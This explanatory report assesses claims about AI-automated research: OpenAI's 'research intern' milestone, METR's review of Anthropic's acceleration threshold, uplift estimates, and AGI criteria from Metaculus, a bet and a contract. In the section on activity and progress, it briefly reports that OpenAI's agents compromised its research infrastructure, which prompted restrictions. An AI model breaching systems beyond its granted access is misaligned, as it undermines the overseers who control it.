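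At OpenAI's developer conference later that month, Tejal Patwardhan, who led the GDPval study, said that the company's models complete more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*. That rate would be low for someone working alone, but interns have supervisors. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had already said that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* Human interns also learn on the job and may need much less help by the end of the summer, but OpenAI's definition does not require its system to do the same.

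The goal for March 2028 has become less ambitious. In a post from earlier in 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote that by then AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research in tandem with its researchers. They argued that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* calls this a retreat from full autonomy and leaves open whether the reasons are technical or social. In September, OpenAI described the future AI researcher as working under human supervision.

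These versions would show very different things. A fully autonomous researcher would have to choose its own questions, which today's agents rarely do. Automating "a significant fraction" of research could mean agents doing more of the work they already do, and by some measures OpenAI might have met that goal already. Without a more exact definition, it will be hard to tell in March 2028 whether the company has succeeded.

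### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to the most quoted figure in its post. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, so for every eight hours a person worked, agents ran for almost 25 hours in total, about as much as one agent running day and night. Before June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked.

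*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output for every human day. But the figure measures time spent, so an agent that follows a dead end for eight hours still adds one agent-workday. Use also varies widely between researchers. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

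In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly, so agents may not account for all of the increase. The evidence that agents help with technical problems is more direct. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for colleagues with faulty experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical support.

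OpenAI had an AI classify whether agents succeeded at tasks that researchers had given them. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty, estimated from the time a person would need. The rates exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may overstate how often the agents succeed, because open-ended research is probably the hardest kind to classify.

Agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. Humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, which are shorter than the tasks of "a few days" in the definition of an intern. The 12-minute horizon that Naam inferred from OpenAI's data suggests that success also falls as tasks get longer.

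OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced into categories based on Epoch AI's six phases. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were producing more text in every category, with notable growth in technical help and experiment monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. Counting text understates the importance of planning, since a decision to abandon a project takes a sentence, while code for the next one may take thousands of lines. But the low share is consistent with OpenAI's description of the work, in which people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system.

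### RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench

Three public benchmarks test parts of the same ability. METR built RE-Bench, and OpenAI built MLE-bench and PaperBench, which outsiders can also run.

RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning problems, such as making code run faster or using small experiments to find good settings for a large training run. METR had 61 experts make 71 attempts under conditions equivalent to those for AI agents. Agents based on the leading models of late 2024 all did better than people when both had two hours, but people overtook the best agent at eight hours and continued to improve with more time.

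MLE-bench uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. An agent trains a model on the competition's data and succeeds if its result would have won a medal against the human entrants. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model tested at the launch in October 2024, would have won at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions.

In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce the main results of 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to divide the task into 8,316 small requirements, and an AI judge checks whether the agent has met them. The best agent at the launch in April 2025, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's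 o1.

Newer models have long since replaced the ones behind these scores. People might no longer beat the newer models on RE-Bench after eight hours, given those models' results on METR's latest coding and optimisation tasks.

RE-Bench and MLE-bench give an agent a number to improve, and PaperBench gives it an idea that someone has already made work. Even perfect scores on all three would therefore not show that the agent can decide what is worth studying, which is the part of research that OpenAI's staff delegate least.

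### Who grades the milestone

The technology site Gear Live (2026) objects that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it, measured it and judged the result itself. The site also points out that the claim covers only well-defined tasks that take days instead of months, with a person directing the work.

The limits make OpenAI's claim easier to believe. In November, METR measured a time horizon of 27 hours, or more than three working days, which is independent evidence that AI can do some of the work in OpenAI's definition. But no model met Epoch AI's standard for employees in its tests that month, which included open-ended research. The claim is therefore plausible for research tasks that someone has already specified clearly, but much less plausible for research in general.

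OpenAI also published some figures that make its agents look less impressive, such as how often people had to intervene. But it has a commercial interest in the result, and it repeated the 3.1 figure in *The work now within reach*, an essay for businesses. The company supports legally requiring AI developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Such reports would be more convincing if outsiders could check the measurements, as METR did at Anthropic in October. These checks would matter even more for the March 2028 goal, which outside benchmarks cannot yet test.

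### Activity and progress

Gear Live also complains that the evidence is mostly about spending and volume. OpenAI largely accepts this, and expects that overall progress will probably not rise as fast as its figures for agent use. As agents take over some tasks, the tasks they cannot do take up a larger share of researchers' time and limit overall progress. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it instantaneous, the researcher can get at most twice as much done.

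The record number of experiments in August shows that experiment counts can be a poor measure of progress. OpenAI had restricted its training environment on 20 July after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Until 6 August, most of the computing power for reinforcement-learning experiments on Astra-class models went into testing new safety and security measures. Further restrictions on 7 August cut the computing power for those models by another 59% within a week, and researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models. All the experiments may have been useful, but their number does not show how much they improved OpenAI's best model.

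### Whether AI research is easy to check

A third objection is that AI research suits current training methods unusually well. Pachocki says these methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. Many AI experiments produce a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text or how fast a program runs. An agent can try an idea, read the result and try again entirely on a computer, and a developer can use the same number as a reward in training.

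This is true of only part of the work. Pachocki calls large training runs experiments that sometimes surprise the people who run them, and says results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable. It can also take years to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing. The tests that models designed for METR in November were of no use to its researchers.

The objection therefore applies much more strongly to the intern than to a fully autonomous researcher. Somebody else gives the intern a well-defined task, so there is usually a clear way to tell whether it has succeeded. Choosing good questions and recognising important results are harder to train by trial and error, so an AI that could also do these would be better evidence of generality.

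### Law, care work and teaching

An AI that could take research projects from a question to a result would have many of the abilities a lawyer needs. It could search large amounts of material, weigh conflicting evidence, find gaps in an argument and write up its conclusions. It could very likely learn to draft a contract. But a lawyer also has to find out what a client really wants, and may not learn for years whether a clause will hold up in court.

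Success in research would be weaker evidence that an AI could teach. It might explain an experiment clearly to other researchers but fail to notice that a ten-year-old had stopped following. Success in research would be weakest as evidence of ability in care work, where someone may have to lift a patient without hurting them, or realise that a patient who says they are fine is in pain. A research system might never have practised anything similar.

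Pachocki writes that to become very useful or very dangerous, AI "just needs to surpass enough" human capabilities. OpenAI could therefore build its automated researcher, with enormous consequences, before it built AGI as defined in its charter. TechRadar's headline promised "full-blown AGI researchers" by 2028, but the article says that such a system would not be full AGI.

An automated researcher might still speed up the development of AI that can do these jobs, for instance by finding ways for AI to learn from fewer examples or without a clear-cut score. To know whether the methods worked, developers would need evidence from law firms, classrooms and care homes. Some of that evidence, such as whether pupils still understand a subject a year later, would take as long to collect as it does now.

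## Measuring how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

OpenAI's claim to have an AI research intern was about what its AI can do. Anthropic has a threshold based instead on whether its models are improving faster because AI helps to build them. An AI might make little difference to that pace despite passing every test of research skill, because all its experiments have to wait for the same computers, while one that fails those tests might still save researchers a great deal of time. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, it objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could automate it.

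Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it, while research acceleration is the factor by which it speeds up overall progress in AI. Acceleration is normally much smaller than uplift because progress also depends on computing power and data, which AI assistance does not directly increase. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that if the Manhattan Project's physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have had an atomic bomb in half the time.

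### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions in the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

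Anthropic's own statements moved closer to this threshold during 2026. According to a July note by Kwa (2026), the company said in April that its acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI and was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that an unpublished version of the report was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor might plausibly exceed two. METR, which read both versions, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

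In early November, Anthropic stated in the document it filed before going public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company had already met it. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

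### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November, after a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

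Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Partway through, it dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

Anthropic also had the right to redact anything non-public. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted this information because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

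Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter either. METR describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. But outsiders could have tried other interpretations instead of having to trust METR's.

### The 1.9-fold estimate

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the day they became available to most employees as the release date.

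The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include or how task difficulty is distributed. The distribution matters because the benchmarks are increasingly saturated. If a model goes from solving 90% of a test to 95%, the gain in capability could be small or large, depending on how hard the remaining tasks are. Under other assumptions, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

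The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the gap may arise because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The public data are stronger evidence that improvement sped up than that its pace doubled. An outsider who gave equal weight to all the published analyses could reasonably estimate a figure well below two, and METR's estimate relies partly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

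METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also arrives at 1.7. Anthropic has probably met its policy's threshold if the policy requires overall progress to double with AI as a plausible main cause. But 1.7 falls short if the policy requires AI alone to double the pace. The policy also uses the fastest rate Anthropic had previously sustained as its baseline, while METR used the average over 19 months that may have been unusually slow.

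### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold.

The starting point is that a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers improve only the algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. Let a be the acceleration of overall progress and s the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. Then algorithmic progress has to speed up by

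m = 1 + (a − 1) / s

Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. This formula gives that range if algorithms previously supplied between half and two-thirds of progress. The estimate also assumes that equal gains on the index always reflect equal proportional gains in training compute and algorithmic efficiency combined. Because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra then uses a wider range of 2 to 3.

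Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, and assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Under this formula, doubling the labour without adding computing power raises the rate by only 41%. Raising the rate by a factor of m requires m² times as much labour, so a factor of 2 to 3 requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

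The last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so each new one takes more work. Hiring used to make up for this, but the number of researchers is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more uplift to keep progress at its new speed. Cotra estimates that the uplift needed after several months is around 10, but calls this figure very uncertain.

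The table shows how the required uplift depends on the first two steps. It leaves out the allowance for harder ideas.

| Acceleration due to AI | Uplift if algorithms supplied two-thirds of earlier progress | Uplift if they supplied half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 1.7 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 2.0 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| 2.9 | 14.8 | 23.0 |

Because the second step squares the result, moderate uncertainty about the acceleration becomes much greater uncertainty about the uplift. METR's published range of 1.1 to 2.9 is compatible with AI that barely helps researchers and with AI that makes them more than twenty times as fast. Kwa uses a simpler formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which has no separate steps for training compute or for ideas getting harder to find. With that formula, an uplift of about 3.5 would double the pace of research.

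Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to claims about a model called Mythos. It describes fourfold uplift as the point at which Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it in exchange for employees who could each do four hours of work in every hour, including thinking, writing and talking. Tenfold uplift here means the same with a factor of ten. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate each other's work and spend much of their time in meetings. The post judged it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even fourfold uplift.

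### The bottleneck argument

Simple arithmetic seems to rule out a tenfold uplift from AI that mainly writes code. Suppose a researcher spends a share f of the week on work that AI makes k times faster, and AI does not help with the rest. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

If coding is half of a researcher's work and AI makes it ten times faster, the researcher works 1.8 times as fast overall. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed. A tenfold overall speed-up would require AI to do 90% of the work instantly, or to make about 95% of it 20 times faster.

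The ceiling of 2 holds only if researchers keep doing the same mix of work, and Kwa's note gives evidence that the mix has changed. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. If each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could at most have doubled the amount they wrote, because the rest of their work would have taken as long as before. Researchers instead seem to use much more code when it takes little time to write. One told METR that some experiments had once not seemed worth a day or two of coding, and that AI now lets people test many more ideas.

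Kwa estimates the value of the extra code using the same kind of formula as Cotra, giving code and other work a weight of one half each. Eight times as much code then gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8, even if AI helps only with coding. The result hardly changes if code and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other.

The estimated uplift is a good deal lower if the new code is worth less than the old. In METR's developer trial of early 2025, developers allowed to use AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per completed task. Adjusting for this with a middle value of 1.8 would reduce the eightfold increase in code to 4.4 and the uplift to 2.1. Some of the code may also be barely useful, because people write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, thinks the real increase in code could be closer to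 2.5 times, which would give an uplift of only 1.6. Kwa's own central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5.

An uplift of 2.5 from coding in the spring could have grown to 10 from all kinds of AI help by the autumn only if AI had also begun to save a lot of time on deciding what to try and interpreting results. In April, Anthropic described gains mainly in engineering, which suggests that this had not happened by the spring. The evidence published since then does not show how much time AI saves on these tasks. An uplift of 3 to 6, from the middle of the table, fits the rest of the evidence better than 10.

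### Why self-reports are weak evidence

In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speed-up from the best internal model averaged about 12 times, even higher than Cotra's figure. METR considered this very loose evidence. A few enthusiasts can raise an average well above what most people experience. In an earlier survey of Anthropic's heaviest users, discussed on wunan's LessWrong page, the median answer was 2 times and the mean was over 3.

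In a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on real issues, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each one. They took about 20% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown is no guide to AI's effect today, and an error of the same size would cut the Slack figure only from 12 to about 8. But the developers were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, which is a good reason not to rely on people's impressions of their own speed.

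In August 2025, METR began trying to repeat the measurement with newer tools and more developers. By February 2026, it had concluded that the new data were unreliable, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. These are probably the people AI helps most, so the estimated speed-up is too low without them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

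People may also report how much faster AI makes them work, when what matters is how much more valuable it makes their work. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents' median estimate was that AI had multiplied their speed by 3, but they thought it had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. For example, someone might use AI to make a chart in an hour that would have taken an eight-hour day by hand. They made the chart eight times as fast, but the gain in value is small if it was never worth a day's work. The respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected the figure to be 2.5 in March 2027.

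Self-reports can understate AI's abilities as well as overstate them. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to support its view that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion but considered the survey weak evidence for it, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic relied on research tests and monitoring as well, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists these as non-public, so outside readers could not use them to check the survey.

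### Other explanations for the acceleration

Benchmark trends avoid the problems of self-reports because they measure model performance, not people's opinions. But they do not show what caused a change, and AI assistance is only one possible cause.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One employee it interviewed thought hiring was the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

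In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a more specific rival explanation, that Anthropic may have switched to large-scale training in reasoning a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared. Nobody credited coding agents with that, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic's scores did not begin rising about twice as fast until late 2025.

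The late switch to reasoning would also help explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when all developers are included, since the earlier data would then already contain OpenAI's speed-up. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted a year, but that doesn't count against this explanation, because OpenAI's lasted too. METR could still be right that AI had become the main cause by October 2026, but its reasons are redacted, and on the public evidence the switch to reasoning is a serious alternative.

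A one-off jump could also look like faster progress. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, puts the recent trend at 29 AECI points a year, which implies about 15 a year before. Anthropic's scores would also have risen 29 points in a year if it had kept its old pace and gained an extra 14 points once from a much better kind of model. Using only public models, one can argue that Claude Mythos, the obvious candidate, caused such a jump and that the pace then returned to normal.

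Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this is harder to believe because the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models kept rising quickly after Mythos. Including those scores raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well. In that case there would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's headline figure.

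### What a doubling would show about general intelligence

AP (2026) reported that METR had found Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's own claim is narrower. It covers only well-specified tasks of the kind that benchmarks can grade, and METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to broader real-world work.

Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, that would not show that the AI was general. Faster chips have sped up AI research for decades, and they are not considered intelligent. A model that only wrote and debugged code could speed up a company's research considerably if people chose the experiments and interpreted the results. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

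The size of the uplift would be more revealing than the doubling itself. If AI made researchers ten times faster overall, the bottleneck formula implies that it would have to help with at least nine-tenths of their work. That would have to include choosing ideas and interpreting results, which models did poorly in Epoch AI's tests in November. An uplift of 3 would be compatible with help on a much narrower range of tasks. A reliable measurement of uplift would be better evidence of breadth than METR's acceleration figure, but nobody outside Anthropic has one.

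A faster pace also doesn't show how far away AGI is or whether the pace will increase again. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argued in September that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. METR's results, published six weeks later, weaken Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration, but a single doubling does not refute the argument about feedback. If ideas keep getting harder to find, as Cotra assumes, all the extra uplift could be needed just to keep progress at its new speed. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Some forecasters brought their dates for fully automated AI research forward to 2027.

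AECI could also rise faster without models improving at some human abilities. If a company doubled its rate of progress on coding, mathematics and science questions, its models could still lack long-term memory storage, for which GPT-5 got zero points in the AGI score.

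## A forecasting question, a bet and a contract that define AGI

Few people who define AGI ever have to decide whether a particular system meets their definition. The forecasting website Metaculus does, because it scores predictions of when AGI will arrive. The judges of a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, will also have to decide. OpenAI and Microsoft faced the same problem until April 2026, because their contract would have ended some of Microsoft's rights once OpenAI had built AGI.

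### The Metaculus criteria

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has four criteria, which it describes as easy for a typical college-educated person. As *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises them, a single system has to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, awarded in a chatbot competition
- score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice test that requires knowledge about the world
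- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, using only the screen and the normal controls, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified". In the wording that Our World in Data (2023) reproduces, it should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name objects while it plays a game. This rules out a bundle of separate programs, but not a single model trained on exactly these tasks that can do little else.

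Metaculus has a stricter question about the first "general" AI, which Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened seven months later. It also has four criteria:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try to unmask the AI and can exchange text, images and audio with it
- assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using a suitable robot body
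- average at least 90% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam from 2021, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt.

### An Atari game holds up the answer

Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February, Ethan Mollick counted three of the four weaker criteria as met: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd challenge by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4. That left only the Atari game.

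Even the three passes are debatable. The Loebner competition last ran in 2019, so Metaculus's administrators had to infer from old transcripts how demanding its judges were. A model that fools casual judges may not meet the standard the administrators chose. The question also requires a "robust" version of the Winograd challenge, so GPT-3's result on the original might not count, though much stronger models have appeared since.

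*Montezuma's Revenge* is hard for learning programs because the player has to do many things right before scoring any points. DeepMind's Agent57 had learned to play it well by 2020, but needed vastly more than 100 hours of play. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* considers the weaker question resolved "in spirit" since that year because of Agent57 and GPT-3. But these were separate systems, and neither could do what the other did. In the post's own tests on video games, OpenAI's computer-using agent, Operator, had trouble with spatial relationships.

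GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a general-purpose model could now learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. Success isn't assured, because the game keeps running while the model thinks, whereas the ARC games stop until the player moves. A tester would probably have to pause it between moves. Someone also has to make the attempt, and a company gains little from showing that its best model can play an Atari game from 1984. The question could therefore stay open for years after a system becomes able to pass.

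The stricter question is weak in a different way because it relies partly on old benchmarks. Leading models long ago matched experts' estimated average on MMLU, but enough errors in one subject's answer key could keep even a perfect model below the required 75% in that subject. Developers have little reason to keep reporting results on APPS. The model car and the long Turing test are more serious obstacles, because they require abilities that no exam score can demonstrate.

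### What the forecast dates mean

In the second half of 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. These forecasts may predate Astra. The forecast for general AI was very uncertain, with its middle half running from March 2028 to October 2036.

The median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was February 2027 in June 2025, August 2027 in October 2025 and June 2028 by June 2026. The expected date moved 16 months later during a year in which models improved enormously. Forecasters may have become more doubtful about AI, or they may have realised that nobody was working on the Atari game, and the date alone can't distinguish these explanations. The median for the stricter question went from April 2030 in February 2025 to October 2033 in October 2025, then back to 2030.

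A delay in resolving the weaker question would also distort forecasts that depend on it. Metaculus asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median answer is 28. If the Atari criterion delayed the official arrival of weak AGI by a year, the measured gap would shrink by a year even if AI were improving no faster.

### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

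Marcus and Brundage made their bet on 30 December 2024. If AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agree that eight passes would be strong evidence of generality. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware.

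The judges have not yet ruled on any of the tasks. The right-hand column is an estimate from the evidence available in December 2026.

| Task | Done by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Unclear |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably |
| Write brief biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious hallucinations | Unclear |
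| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Partly |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably |
| Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain description or with a non-expert's guidance | Partly |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Not shown |
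| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Arguable |
| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably |

The AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human help.

The evidence is strongest for the proofs. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten open mathematical problems, and it published 249 pages of manuscripts along with computer-checkable proofs, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's article *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). Astra later converted the Navier–Stokes proof into computer-checkable form too. As far as is publicly known, no system has yet taken the bet's own test, which requires an AI to successfully convert the proofs in all 20 of a set of papers from different areas of mathematics. A system that succeeded on 97% of papers would fail the test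 almost half the time.

The same results are the best candidates for a Nobel-calibre discovery. The Navier–Stokes problem is among the most famous in mathematics, so the proof's importance is hardly in doubt. But there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the judges would have to decide whether a theorem counts as a scientific discovery and whether this one shifted a paradigm. They would also have to check that a result was new. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems, but it had found solutions already in the literature.

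Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result meets much of the bet's video game condition, since the games were new to it and full of original puzzles. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) adds that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May, after about 112,000 steps. But *Pokémon Red* is an old game with many published guides, and the bet's "almost any" new game includes fast three-dimensional ones.

Length is no longer the difficulty in the bet's programming task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take people years, provided the results were easy to check. It predicted 90% reliability only for tasks that take people hours or days. The bet requires reliable, bug-free code, possibly for someone who can't say precisely what they want. Most professional programmers would also fail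 if judges took "bug-free" literally.

If AI fails at both the books and the screenplays, it has to succeed at every other task on the list to reach eight. A disagreement over whether an obituary is engaging could then determine whether AI counts as general.

This is why several people thought Marcus had got generous terms. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a passage reproduced on the page *Miles Brundage*, worried that AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery but fall just short of a Pulitzer-quality book, and that Marcus would still claim victory. The threshold of eight gives Brundage some protection, because AI can miss the book and one other task. But Alexander is still right about the difficulty. By the bettors' own account, only four of the tasks can be expected of ordinary adults, while four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. Hardly anyone could do eight of the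 ten, so a loss for Brundage would be weak evidence that AI falls short of an ordinary person.

At ten-to-one odds, Brundage needed about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average (20,000 / 22,000). Early forecasts on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. Marcus and Brundage warn against reading the odds as a sign of Marcus's confidence.

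Their rules avoid the problem that has delayed the Metaculus question. A task counts if it is technically feasible at modest cost, which they put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has found it worth doing. But the judges may therefore have to estimate what an AI could do if somebody tried. They can take months to decide, so the result may not be known until well into 2028.

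### The clause in Microsoft's contract

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion. OpenAI insisted on a clause under which Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. Huxiu describes the clause as insurance for OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity, on the grounds that AGI is too important to become one company's private property. The contract did not clearly define AGI.

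Microsoft's much larger investment in 2023 came with a second trigger. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end when OpenAI had a system that could generate a certain amount of profit, reportedly around $100 billion.

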